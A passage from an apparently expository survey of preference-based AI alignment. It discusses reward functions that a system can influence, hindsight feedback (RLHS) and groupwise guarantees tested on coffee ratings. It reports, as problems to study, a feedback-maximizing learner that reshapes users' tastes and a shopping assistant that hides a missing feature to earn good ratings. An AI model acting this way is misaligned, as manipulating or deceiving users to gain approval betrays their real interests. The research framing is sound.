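Sincere feedback can also be a poor guide if the system has changed what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models this problem using a reward function with a parameter that can change over time and that the system's actions can influence. The same event can therefore be good under a user's earlier preferences and bad under their later ones.

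Suppose a user values thorough answers at 0.8 and brief ones at 0. After 20 brief answers in a row, the user comes to value brief answers at 1 and thorough ones at 0. The table compares two policies over 1,000 rounds.

| Standard for judging the answers | Always thorough | Always brief |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time of each answer | 800 | 980 |
| Original preferences | 800 | 0 |
| Later preferences | 0 | 1,000 |

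A learner that maximizes feedback as it arrives will change the user's taste. Kausik and colleagues' framework for internal states also adds up the benchmark's rewards according to the user's state at each step, so changing the user would count as the best policy, and a learner that did so would have low regret. Scoring rewards by the user's original preferences prevents this, but it would also stop an assistant from helping someone acquire a taste they are later glad to have. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define the goal and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

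### Better feedback and guarantees for each group

One reply is to ask for feedback later, when users know more. *RLHS* (2025) argues that people who rate an answer immediately have to predict its consequences, and that a system can learn to make those predictions too optimistic. Its method simulates what happens after the answer and collects feedback on the outcome. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. For instance, a shopping assistant that hid a product's missing feature would be rated poorly, because the simulated buyer would discover the problem. Later feedback helps less when preferences have changed, because a user whose tastes have shifted may sincerely approve of the shift.

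Giving each group its own guarantee addresses the neglect of minorities. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), a developer lists groups in advance, based on information the system can observe, such as account settings. The groups may overlap. The benchmark for each group is the fixed mix of responses that maximizes that group's average reward.

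The algorithm keeps a mix of responses for every group. It draws responses for each user from a weighted combination of the mixes for that user's groups, and each comparison updates all of those mixes. A group's weight rises when its mix would have beaten what the user was shown. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds. As data accumulate, every group gets at least the share of its best average reward that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group have the same favorite response, and the policy is free to choose it, that share approaches 100%.

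The number of groups hardly affects how much data the algorithm needs, but it needs more data for small groups. Suppose there are three responses, ten groups and a 5% chance of failure, and one group contains 30% of users. After a million comparisons, under the bound, no fixed mix of responses can beat the learned policy within that group by more than about 7 percentage points, counting wins minus losses. After 10,000 comparisons, the limit is 75 points, which is a very weak guarantee.

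Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the group that did worst, the best fixed mix earned 1.08 times as much as the new policy and 1.28 times as much as Nash learning on the whole population. A uniform mix of the coffees, with a ratio of 1.12, would also have been better for that group than Nash learning. The researchers chose some of the groups because their preferences differed from the average, so these groups were likely to benefit from separate treatment.

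The method helps only with differences that the groups capture. If users' types are unrelated to anything the system observes about them, every group has the same 70/30 mix of the two types, and showing everyone A meets the guarantee. The developer could group users by choices they made before training, but this brings back the difficulty of inferring types. The guarantee also covers only the final policy, while users in training see one response that the algorithm picks at random.

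No algorithm can decide which groups should count or how much. Zhong and colleagues take as given the list of groups, their weights and which preferences count as acceptable, and they recommend making the rule for combining preferences an explicit choice. Brodkey and colleagues point to a rule that Latham and Moharrami developed in 2026, which maximizes average reward while guaranteeing protected groups a minimum. This rule would be easy to state in public. In the three-response example, a minimum of 0.3 for type 2 leads the assistant to show A and C equally often. Type 1 then gets 0.8, and the average is 0.65. Each further 0.1 for type 2 lowers the average by about 0.017. Users and regulators could debate this trade-off without knowing how the learner works.
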